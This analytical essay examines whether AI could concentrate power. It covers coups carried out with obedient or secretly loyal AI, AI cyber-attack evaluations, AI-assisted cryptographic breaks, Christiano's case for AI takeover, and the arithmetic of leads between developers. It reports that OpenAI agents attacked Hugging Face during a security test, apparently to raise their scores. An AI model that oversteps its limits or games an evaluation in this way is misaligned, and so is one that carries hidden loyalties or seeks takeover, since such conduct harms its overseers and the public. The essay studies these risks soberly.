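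Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far smarter, which is close to what Vinge called strong superhumanity. A million chimpanzees would not build a telescope, and a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's would bring new power almost by definition. Such a mind would be hard to recognise, because a system that tries ten thousand approaches and reports the one that works may look insightful when its only advantages are speed and numbers. Bostrom thinks each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so a group that achieved one might not stay limited to it.

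### Rulers who no longer need people

Even AI systems no better than the people they replace could bring a new kind of political power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, prison guards and tax collectors, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building.

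*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI labour could remove the check that officials provide by being able to refuse illegal orders. Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if 30 officials each carry out a part of it, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of obeying. The order would succeed about 4 percent of the time. If obedient machines replaced 27 of the officials, it would succeed about 73 percent of the time. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so obedience can spread as well as refusal, and the chance of success with 30 officials is probably higher than 4 percent. The check still weakens as fewer people are in a position to refuse.

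Rulers have tried before to make sure that the people they depend on stay loyal. Byzantine emperors, for example, hired Scandinavian bodyguards because foreigners had fewer ties to local rivals. But every extra guard is another person who might refuse, inform or take a bribe. Because hiring more people makes the problem worse, reliable AI labour would be a new kind of power.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could give one person or a small group new kinds of power. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey him personally in the armed forces or the civil service. Someone with access to training could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which would persist as other institutions adopted them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

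All of this requires three conditions to hold at once. The AI systems must do enough of the work, including the use of physical force, which would require far more capable robots than exist today. They must obey one person rather than the law. And everyone else must lack comparable systems or notice too late.

Critics can dispute each condition. Armies are slow to give machines control of weapons, though Davidson and his co-authors expect competition between states to push them towards it. A plotter might also need only a small force if the rest of the army hesitated. Developers can train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and a system that reliably refused would be a greater obstacle than a frightened conscript. The three researchers recommend such training, along with audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the most dangerous capabilities. But whoever controls training can remove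 the refusal from every copy at once, much faster than anyone could retrain a whole army.

A ruler would also still depend on people outside the government. Power-station workers, data-centre technicians and taxpayers could go on strike, and AI removes their influence only when it can do their jobs too. No government has ever run without the cooperation of many people, so there is no past case to test the argument against. The reasoning about incentives is strong, but it is little help in predicting when the conditions might hold.

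### A simulated attack on a company network

Cybersecurity offers better evidence because researchers can test how well AI models carry out attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to gain full control. With a fixed computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

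No model completed the whole attack before April 2026, when the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview with a larger budget. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps with the larger budget and never completed the attack.

This is roughly what we would expect from the 30-step example. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended an attempt, models that averaged 16 and 22 steps would have got about 95 and 98 percent of steps right. The newer model made about half as many errors and could do something that no earlier model had done.

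Whether this is a new kind of power depends on who has it. A skilled person could carry out the same attack in two or three working days, so a government with a staff of hackers gains speed and scale, while a criminal who could never have hired such people gains a new ability. The test leaves out much of what makes real attacks difficult. The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alert. The institute said it therefore could not tell whether the model could break into a well-defended system. The result does show that models can now link many steps together, which they used to fail to do.

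### What the cryptographic discoveries confirm

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. A method that solved them quickly would be a new kind of power in the strict sense, because even millions of ordinary computers running the old methods could not decrypt the same messages soon enough to matter.

Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. If anyone built a large enough one, it could break RSA and other widely used cryptographic methods, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has adopted replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM sets up shared keys for encrypted communication, and ML-DSA creates and checks digital signatures.

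AI had already helped to rule out one possible addition to this list. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that a researcher using Mythos Preview had developed an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme under NIST review. HAWK's designers later withdrew it, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Because HAWK was still a candidate, the attack gave nobody the power to forge signatures on a widely used system, but it showed that AI-assisted work could defeat a scheme that human experts were seriously considering.

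On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems that underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time grows far more slowly with problem size than anyone had thought possible. The best public assessment is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, some of whom had seen the results two weeks before publication. It concludes that, at the sizes in the NIST standards, the new method needs vastly more computation than the best existing attacks, which are already infeasible. The new method would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

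A method can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(n/4) operations, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). At a size of 256, the old attack takes 2⁶⁴ operations and the new one 2¹²⁸⁰. The new attack becomes faster only at sizes near 16,000, where both need more than 2³⁹⁰⁰ operations. CIRG also explains that the real method gains its advantage as each component of the lattice gets bigger, while the NIST standards get stronger by adding components of a fixed size.

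Anthropic said it had tried and failed to turn the result into a practical threat. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more efficient kind that both standards use. The other three papers made the company more confident in unstructured lattices. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether any improvement will make the real standards easier to break. More generally, Mallory Knodel writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break a system that relies on it.

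Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American military and intelligence networks, made a more worrying but much vaguer announcement. It told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to stronger encryption, and said new discoveries by AI companies, together with progress in quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, and declined to name the companies.

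CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also said, in a separate statement with two other government offices, that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The two statements are compatible, because a weakness that only a few states could exploit might be neither immediate nor widespread and still be serious for people whose information must stay secret for decades. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said they "strongly support" the government's guidance, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*.

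The public record therefore confirms that AI now contributes original results to cryptography, and that the US government takes at least one unpublished discovery seriously. It does not show whether anyone can break an encryption method in current use, which method is at risk, or how much of the work AI did. One public paper points to a slower danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a result of 23 November in which AI-assisted optimisation made a theoretical quantum attack on RSA more efficient. That would bring a break closer, but the attacker would still need a quantum computer.

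It is also hard to know how often AI fails at this work. CIRG has asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort the companies spent on each. Without those figures, the public sees only the successes, and two successes in three attempts would suggest much greater capability than two in three thousand.

If AI does break a common cryptographic method, the resulting power will last until everyone has switched to another, which takes a long time. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch how they set up keys on the most important systems, until the end of 2031 for signatures on those systems, and until 2035 for everything else. Switching also cannot protect messages that intelligence services have already copied and stored, hoping to read them later.

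### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against expecting new power soon. They distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are not born more intelligent than their ancestors of a thousand years ago, but they are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. A very capable machine without such tools and institutions could have little power.

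Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Factory owners needed about forty years to get large gains from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Better motors alone would not have shortened that time much. Adoption is slower still for medicines, vehicles and other products that can kill people, because they need real-world testing and independent approval.

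High scores can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer reported good accuracy, but an outside study found that it missed two thirds of cases. Part of its apparent accuracy came from using data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use.

Recent events give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude produced what appears to be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, called this humanity's greatest intellectual achievement and said that many physicists would consider the atomic bomb a "homework problem" next to it. If so, the proof was a greater intellectual feat than the bomb but has brought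 far less power. So far, it has mostly let mathematicians remove an unproven assumption from other theorems. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang thinks AI no longer lacks raw intelligence but still lacks technical setup, context and know-how. Wang expects this gap to close soon, while Narayanan and Kapoor think closing it will take most of the effort.

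Their argument is weaker for hostile uses. A thief, unlike a hospital, doesn't need evidence, permission or trained staff before relying on a new system. Slow adoption can even increase an attacker's power, because it also delays defences. The move to new encryption, for example, may take until 2035 because of old equipment, tight budgets and many separate suppliers, which also slow the adoption of useful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and can search their own systems for weaknesses before attackers do. The companies' private warnings to the US government are an example, but they helped only because the companies chose to give them.

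### Christiano's case for AI takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made the opposite case in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He believes there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In the transcript that Christiano and Wiblin published, he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth. He says anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

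His argument combines all three of Bostrom's forms. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster. He expects them to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, using drones and robots, and developing new weapons.

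Of these advantages, hacking faces the fewest of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since it needs no factory and nobody's consent. The evidence for it is also the best. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test, apparently to get better scores. Christiano argues that this followed nearly the same path as an attempted takeover would. But he also says the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. The incident is therefore better evidence about what AI systems can do than about what they would try to do.

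Persuasion needs consent, but AI systems could seek it from millions of people at once and could get some of it by deception. But people talk to one another, rivals would use AI to respond, and most political institutions take months or years to change hands. Factories have to build robots and drones. An AI system could take control of existing machines instead, but it could use only as many as people had already built. New weapons may be the slowest route. A design on a computer still needs materials, experiments and production, and faster thinking cannot speed up a chemical reaction or a cell culture.

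Christiano's favourite example of rapid progress is mathematics, which has none of these obstacles. A proof requires no laboratory or factory, and a computer can often check it. He says that AI advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than the whole previous decade had, and asks what would happen if AI research went the same way. He admits that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power. Making weapons or running a country is messier still, so the speed of progress in mathematics is weaker evidence of how fast AI could progress there.

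He also cites a test of paid freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that AI systems completed less than 2 percent of them acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40 percent. If each job were a chain of 30 equal steps, reliability per step would have risen from 88 to 97 percent. That is a smaller change than the headline figures suggest, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to hire a person, because customers pay for finished jobs.

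Christiano has no mathematical model behind his estimates and says any number is subjective opinion. He thinks developing AI by the fastest and easiest route would carry roughly a 50 percent chance of takeover, but hopes the real risk is much lower because people will be more careful. Infobae notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi quotes the interviewer's summary of another estimate, a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. That estimate concerns AI's capability, while the September figures concern whether a loss of control will happen.

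The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about whether people will keep AI systems tightly restricted. They expect companies to limit what their systems may do, because accidents cost money and bring in regulators. Christiano thinks that refusing to use AI will itself become risky once competitors and other countries rely on it. Under that pressure, people could give AI systems access to factories, bank accounts and weapons long before any system could seize them. AI would then gain its power through slow adoption.

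## How a small lead grows or shrinks

If two companies' AI systems both double in capability every four months, the ratio between them stays the same. A company that starts with twice the other's capability still has twice as much after ten doublings, when both have grown about a thousandfold. Fast growth alone therefore doesn't establish the fourth step in the argument about power, that some groups gain faster than others.

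### The arithmetic of a three-month lead

People usually describe a lead in AI as a length of time, but the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's also depends on how fast the leader is growing. Suppose a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, three months behind. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's. In the last four rows, both grow along a hyperbola, the simplest case of singular growth, and the time left is how long it takes for the leader's capability to reach infinity in the equation.

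| Growth | Leader's capability ÷ follower's |
|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 1.2 |
| Doubling every four months | 1.7 |
| Doubling every month | 8 |
| Hyperbola, 12 months left | 1.25 |
| Hyperbola, 3 months left | 2 |
| Hyperbola, 1 month left | 4 |
| Hyperbola, 3 days left | about 31 |

With m months left, the ratio on the hyperbola is (m + 3)/m. It rises without limit as m approaches zero, even though the follower stays three months behind. A milder speed-up also raises the ratio. If the doubling time drops from four months to one, the ratio for the same three-month lead rises from 1.7 to 8.

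A lead in capability can produce a larger or smaller lead in power, depending on the task. A company with 1.7 times its rival's capability may win nearly every customer who wants the best system but gain nothing on jobs that both systems do well. When an ability appears only past a threshold, such as completing a whole attack on a network, the lead in time matters more than the ratio of capability. A company three months ahead would be the only one with that ability for that long, which is enough time to break into many networks but not to build an army.

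In practice, followers also grow at different rates from their leaders. If the leader doubles every four months and the follower every five, the ratio between them doubles every twenty months, so two companies that start level differ by a factor of eight after five years.

### The lead and the length of the takeoff

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the standard definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom argued that whether the first project to build very capable AI would get one depends on the length of its head start and the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

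If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. If it lasts decades, a head start of a few months hardly matters, and several projects go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome. In the technological races Bostrom looked at, such as those for nuclear weapons and satellites, the follower was typically a few months to a few years behind.

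The timing of progress within the takeoff matters too. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and nearly all the progress comes in the last three months. A rival six months behind will still be in the slow part when the leader finishes, even though the head start was only half as long as the takeoff.

Bostrom also distinguished having such an advantage from using it. A government might hold back because its members disagree, because a bid for domination could fail, or because it already has most of what it wants. He thought such reasons would restrain an AI system with its own goals less than they restrain people.

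The comparison works best when the head start stays fixed during the takeoff, but the head start may change. A rival that steals the leader's latest system catches up within hours, at least until the leader builds the next one. A rival that sees itself falling behind may also try to stop the leader by other means.

### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a sudden local jump, in which one project's system would improve itself and the gains would not spread to other projects. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could go to the Moon. He also doubted that rival projects could trade improvements, because a part designed for one artificial mind might be useless in another.

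Hanson thought that innovation consists mostly of small improvements made in many places. A company buys nearly everything it uses from other companies, and its own discoveries leak out through products, employees and imitators. To outgrow the world, a single project would have to improve its tools faster than everyone else combined could improve theirs. Hanson saw little sign of that in the earlier jumps in growth, and the new methods had spread afterward. He also thought that an intelligent system needs a vast store of detailed knowledge, which no small team could write for itself.

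So far, AI development looks more like Hanson's picture. Leading models learn from an enormous body of human writing and need chips from a worldwide industry, and methods that work in one company's models usually work in another's. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens after AI takes over the work of improving AI, which has not happened yet. METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, while the estimate that included other developers' models was lower. This might be an early sign that Yudkowsky was right, but it would also fit Anthropic simply having had a good year.

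Christiano defended a view between these two in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, while the last doubling of world output took about two decades.

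Christiano expected gradual progress mainly because, before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous effect, someone will probably build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. When a technology is valuable, many people work on it, and they are unlikely to miss an easy and very large improvement until one project finds it. He argued that human evolution was different because natural selection had not been favoring technological ability all along. Apes could therefore become much better at technology quite suddenly, once the abilities it needs began to help with survival. AI developers are trying to make useful systems all along, so they should find the gains more gradually.

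In a world economy that doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's output only 1.2 times its rival's. This makes a single winner less likely in Christiano's version, but doesn't rule one out. His definition concerns total output, which could double in four years while one country received nearly all the growth. AI capability inside a company can also rise much faster than world output, because it takes time to find customers and build factories and roads.

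### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He expects growth to keep speeding up once AI and robots can do all human work, although he notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. In the simplest version, without trade or copying, each country's output follows

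Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the pace. A country that starts twice as large reaches infinity in half the time. Suppose k is such that a country with an output of 2 gets there in year 10, and its neighbour starts with 1. The ratio between them is 3 in year 5 and 11 in year 9. As the larger country approaches infinity in year 10, the smaller one has only doubled.

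The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To outgrow the rest of the world on its own, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Davidson finds it plausible that a lead in AI could take the United States past half by itself, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. A share of one quarter can't rise eightfold, so this makes sense only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's does. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent of world output.

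A bloc with a bare majority pulls ahead very slowly, though. In Davidson's equation, a bloc with 51 percent of output has to grow about 25-fold before it is twice as large as the rest, and 2,400-fold before it has 99 percent. A bloc that starts with 70 percent has to grow roughly 74-fold to reach 99 percent. The smaller the initial majority, the longer the equation has to hold and the more time the others have to copy.

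No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips. Davidson suggests that a break in trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. A country with 60 percent of total output would then still have 60 percent, but only because every country had lost the same proportion. If the leader's output fell to a third and the others' only to a half, each side would have 20 percent of the old total, and the leader would lose its majority. Davidson thinks gradual separation is more likely than a sudden break.

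He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' advice to, say, German manufacturers. German companies would then produce the new robots and learn how to build them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies and citizens richer.

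A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets will be much easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know them and no human spies can join the team. On this view, a head start of years would certainly be enough for even a small country to outgrow the rest, and months might be, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good point about gossip and job changes, which now spread much knowledge, but having AI systems do the research also concentrates the secrets in one place. A thief who copies the file containing a trained model gets the equivalent of an entire research staff, and rivals can still take apart the country's exports to learn how they work.

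Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to hold back authoritarian states. The allies would have to trust one another, because if 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding agreement might prevent that.

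Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that claimed 90 percent of the rest of that energy would keep its share even after its rivals caught up in technology. It would increase its share only if being first let it claim more than 90 percent.

Davidson also does the calculation for a single company, which would need more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other productive capital, worth about $400 trillion in total. A company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months before it lost its monopoly on the best AI would need to double its capital every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. With a doubling time of one year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. He later added that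 faster doubling is more plausible if a software intelligence explosion comes first, but he still considers this outcome unlikely.

### Copying against computing power

Copying narrows a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, who can copy too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

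Poorer companies have an incentive to find more efficient methods, but testing those methods takes computing power, and richer companies can hire away the people who find them. Followers gain more by imitating the leader than by finding new methods themselves. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a follower who learned every secret on release day would need about three months to train a new model.

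Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one, favours followers most clearly, because the company with the best model has no better one to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the leader's general abilities with several times less computing power, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power without closing it. The savings are larger for narrow skills, but they have limits. When researchers distilled the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which scores about 80 percent on a test of competition mathematics, a version with 14 billion parameters scored 70 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent.

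Copying can keep a faster leader's advantage from growing indefinitely. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every four months, while the follower's would double every eight months without copying. If copying closes a tenth of the gap, measured in doublings, each month, the gap settles at 1.25 doublings, where copying exactly offsets the follower's slower research. The leader is then about 2.4 times as capable as the follower and five months ahead.

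If both sides' own research then becomes twice as fast while copying works as before, the gap settles at 2.5 doublings. The lag is still five months, but the leader is now 5.7 times as capable as the follower. The difference in capability can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays the same.

Leaders can make copying harder by keeping their best models private, so that followers can't train on the outputs. Governments can also restrict followers' access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules against renting foreign data centres to Chinese companies, and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI has delayed releases as a result. Shared suppliers normally help a follower, since an improvement in Nvidia's chips reaches every customer. A country that has to replace those suppliers loses that benefit.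 Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, for example, performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips when running a model.

Theft gets around some of these barriers, but a stolen model still needs chips to run on. Someone with a tenth of the leader's chips can run about a tenth as many copies. That is enough for a spy agency planning a few attacks, but it is a serious handicap in a race where the copies do the research. If AI systems do most of the research, the company with more chips also has more researchers and can use the gains to extend its lead. Epoch AI expects this effect to become important within a few years, and to widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

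Diminishing returns can shrink a lead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer that multiplies its training compute by 3.6 each year with one that keeps to a budget of $1,000. The gap between their models' prediction errors grows at first and later shrinks, because each further increase in compute removes less of the leader's remaining error. The gap shrinks only if the other developer keeps improving, which it can do if the same money buys better training every year. But small differences in error can decide whether a system finishes a long task, so models may have similar average errors well before they have similar abilities.

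### The measured lag of open models

The best-studied gap in AI is between closed models, which companies run on their own computers, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Epoch AI compared the two every day from January to late May 2026 on its Capabilities Index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared their hacking skills in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch published its own comparison of hacking skills in October, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest general comparison is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, from 3 December 2026, in which the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

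| Comparison | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, open model not clearly worse | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, open model scores higher | 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| Barry, index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | 3 months |

Epoch AI's headline figure of a four-month lag favors open models, because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at Epoch's measured rate of 14 points a year. An 8-point gap corresponds to about 3.4 times as much training computing power, using the conversion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

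Public tests probably also overstate how good open models are, since developers may tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Its data are imperfect, but the same correction would raise Raschka's estimate from three months to nearly six. A single test can mislead even more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. Barry's index, which combines several tests, puts the same model more than half a year behind.

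It is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch found that the average lag on the general index was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four in early 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and had since fallen. But the open models in its July comparison had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so one release can add half a year to a lead that followers had been closing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

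Raschka's figures depend on when models are released. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, only because time had passed. Other leading open models since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind on release, with no steady trend. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as chips become harder to get and distillation becomes harder to do. This forecast is drawn from news reports, and nobody has measured such a gap yet.

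If capability doubles every four months, a lag of three to seven months makes closed models 1.7 to 3.4 times as capable. If capability doubled every month, the same lag would make them 8 to 128 times as capable. Recent lags are therefore of little use in predicting how large a lead would be during an intelligence explosion.

They also don't measure the gap between the leading company and its nearest rival. On the ranking that Tom's Hardware cites, OpenAI, Google and Meta all come between Anthropic's best public model and the best Chinese one, so the public gap between the leading companies is smaller than the gap between Anthropic and the best Chinese model. The private gap could be larger, because companies release some models late or never, and outsiders cannot see how far each company has got.

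Open models can make their users more powerful without catching up with the leading models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks in October, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. Z.ai had at first given only selected security partners access to the model. If developers of open models hold back their most dangerous systems for longer, publicly available open models will fall further behind even if the developers' research keeps pace.

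## When shifting power and different goals lead to conflict

The last step in the argument about power is that groups become dangerous to one another when their strength grows unevenly and their goals differ. Different goals alone cannot explain the danger, since nearly all rivals have them and most never fight. Political scientists therefore ask when two sides that both dislike war can still end up fighting.

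### Why not make a deal?

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should always be some deal both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why leaders who understand this sometimes fight anyway.

His example is two people who have to divide $100. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If one of them would win nine times out of ten, fighting is worth $70 to that person, who will demand more, but some splits are still better for both than fighting. In general, suppose A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. Both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to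 war.

Unequal power therefore does not cause war by itself. Every balance of power has a matching deal, and the weaker side simply gets less.

Fearon finds two main ways in which bargaining can still fail. One is secrecy. If both people are certain that they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating their strength and sometimes by hiding it. Proving an advantage can also mean losing it. In 1904, for example, Japan could not have shown Russia why it expected to do well without giving away its plans. A government whose AI system has found a weakness in a rival's networks is in the same position, because the rival would repair the weakness as soon as it saw the proof.

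The commitment problem can lead to war even when neither side has a secret. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee of restraint to war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising side is dominant. Fearon stresses that a declining side may attack first even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it would have to accept.

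War can happen under these conditions, but it is not certain. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### A worked case

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining fails when power shifts a lot in a short time. Suppose two groups divide a prize worth 1 a year. The group losing power has a 0.6 probability of winning a war today. War permanently destroys 20 percent of the prize, and the winner keeps the rest. Both groups value each year's payoff at 0.9 of the previous year's, so the whole prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

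War today is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 to the declining group. To prevent it, the rising group can hand over at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. Suppose that power shifts once and then stays fixed, and that the rising group afterwards concedes only what its rival could win by fighting. If the declining group's chance of winning is then p, those later concessions are worth 8p next year, or 7.2p today. Peace is therefore worth at most

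1 + 7.2p

This is less than 4.8 if p is below about 0.53. If the rising group promised more in later years and kept its promise, both groups would be better off than in a war, but the rising group would have no reason to keep it.

If each group's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, the rival starts out two thirds as strong as the declining group. When p is 0.53, it is about 89 percent as strong. Peace therefore fails if the rival's relative strength grows by more than about 34 percent in the year, even though the rival may still be weaker.

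Equal growth doesn't create this problem, no matter how fast it is. If both groups become a thousand times as strong, p stays at 0.6, peace is worth up to 5.3, and a deal is possible.

When growth is unequal, the speed of the shift in power affects whether the groups fight. Suppose the declining group's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If this happens in one year, peace is worth at most 3.2 to the declining group, so it fights. If it happens in five equal yearly steps, the rising group can keep the peace, because each year's loss is small enough for that year's prize to make up. The rising group concedes 91 percent of the prize in the first year and slightly less in each of the next four. After that, the declining group's share drops to 24 percent.

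The threshold also depends on which group keeps what peace saves. In the calculation so far, as in Fearon's, the rising group sets the terms and keeps all the savings. In Powell's version, the declining group makes the offers and keeps the savings. It then gets 0.2 + 0.8p in every later year instead of 0.8p, which raises the value of peace to 2.8 + 7.2p. The table shows how many times the rising group's strength relative to the declining group must multiply within a year for peace to fail.

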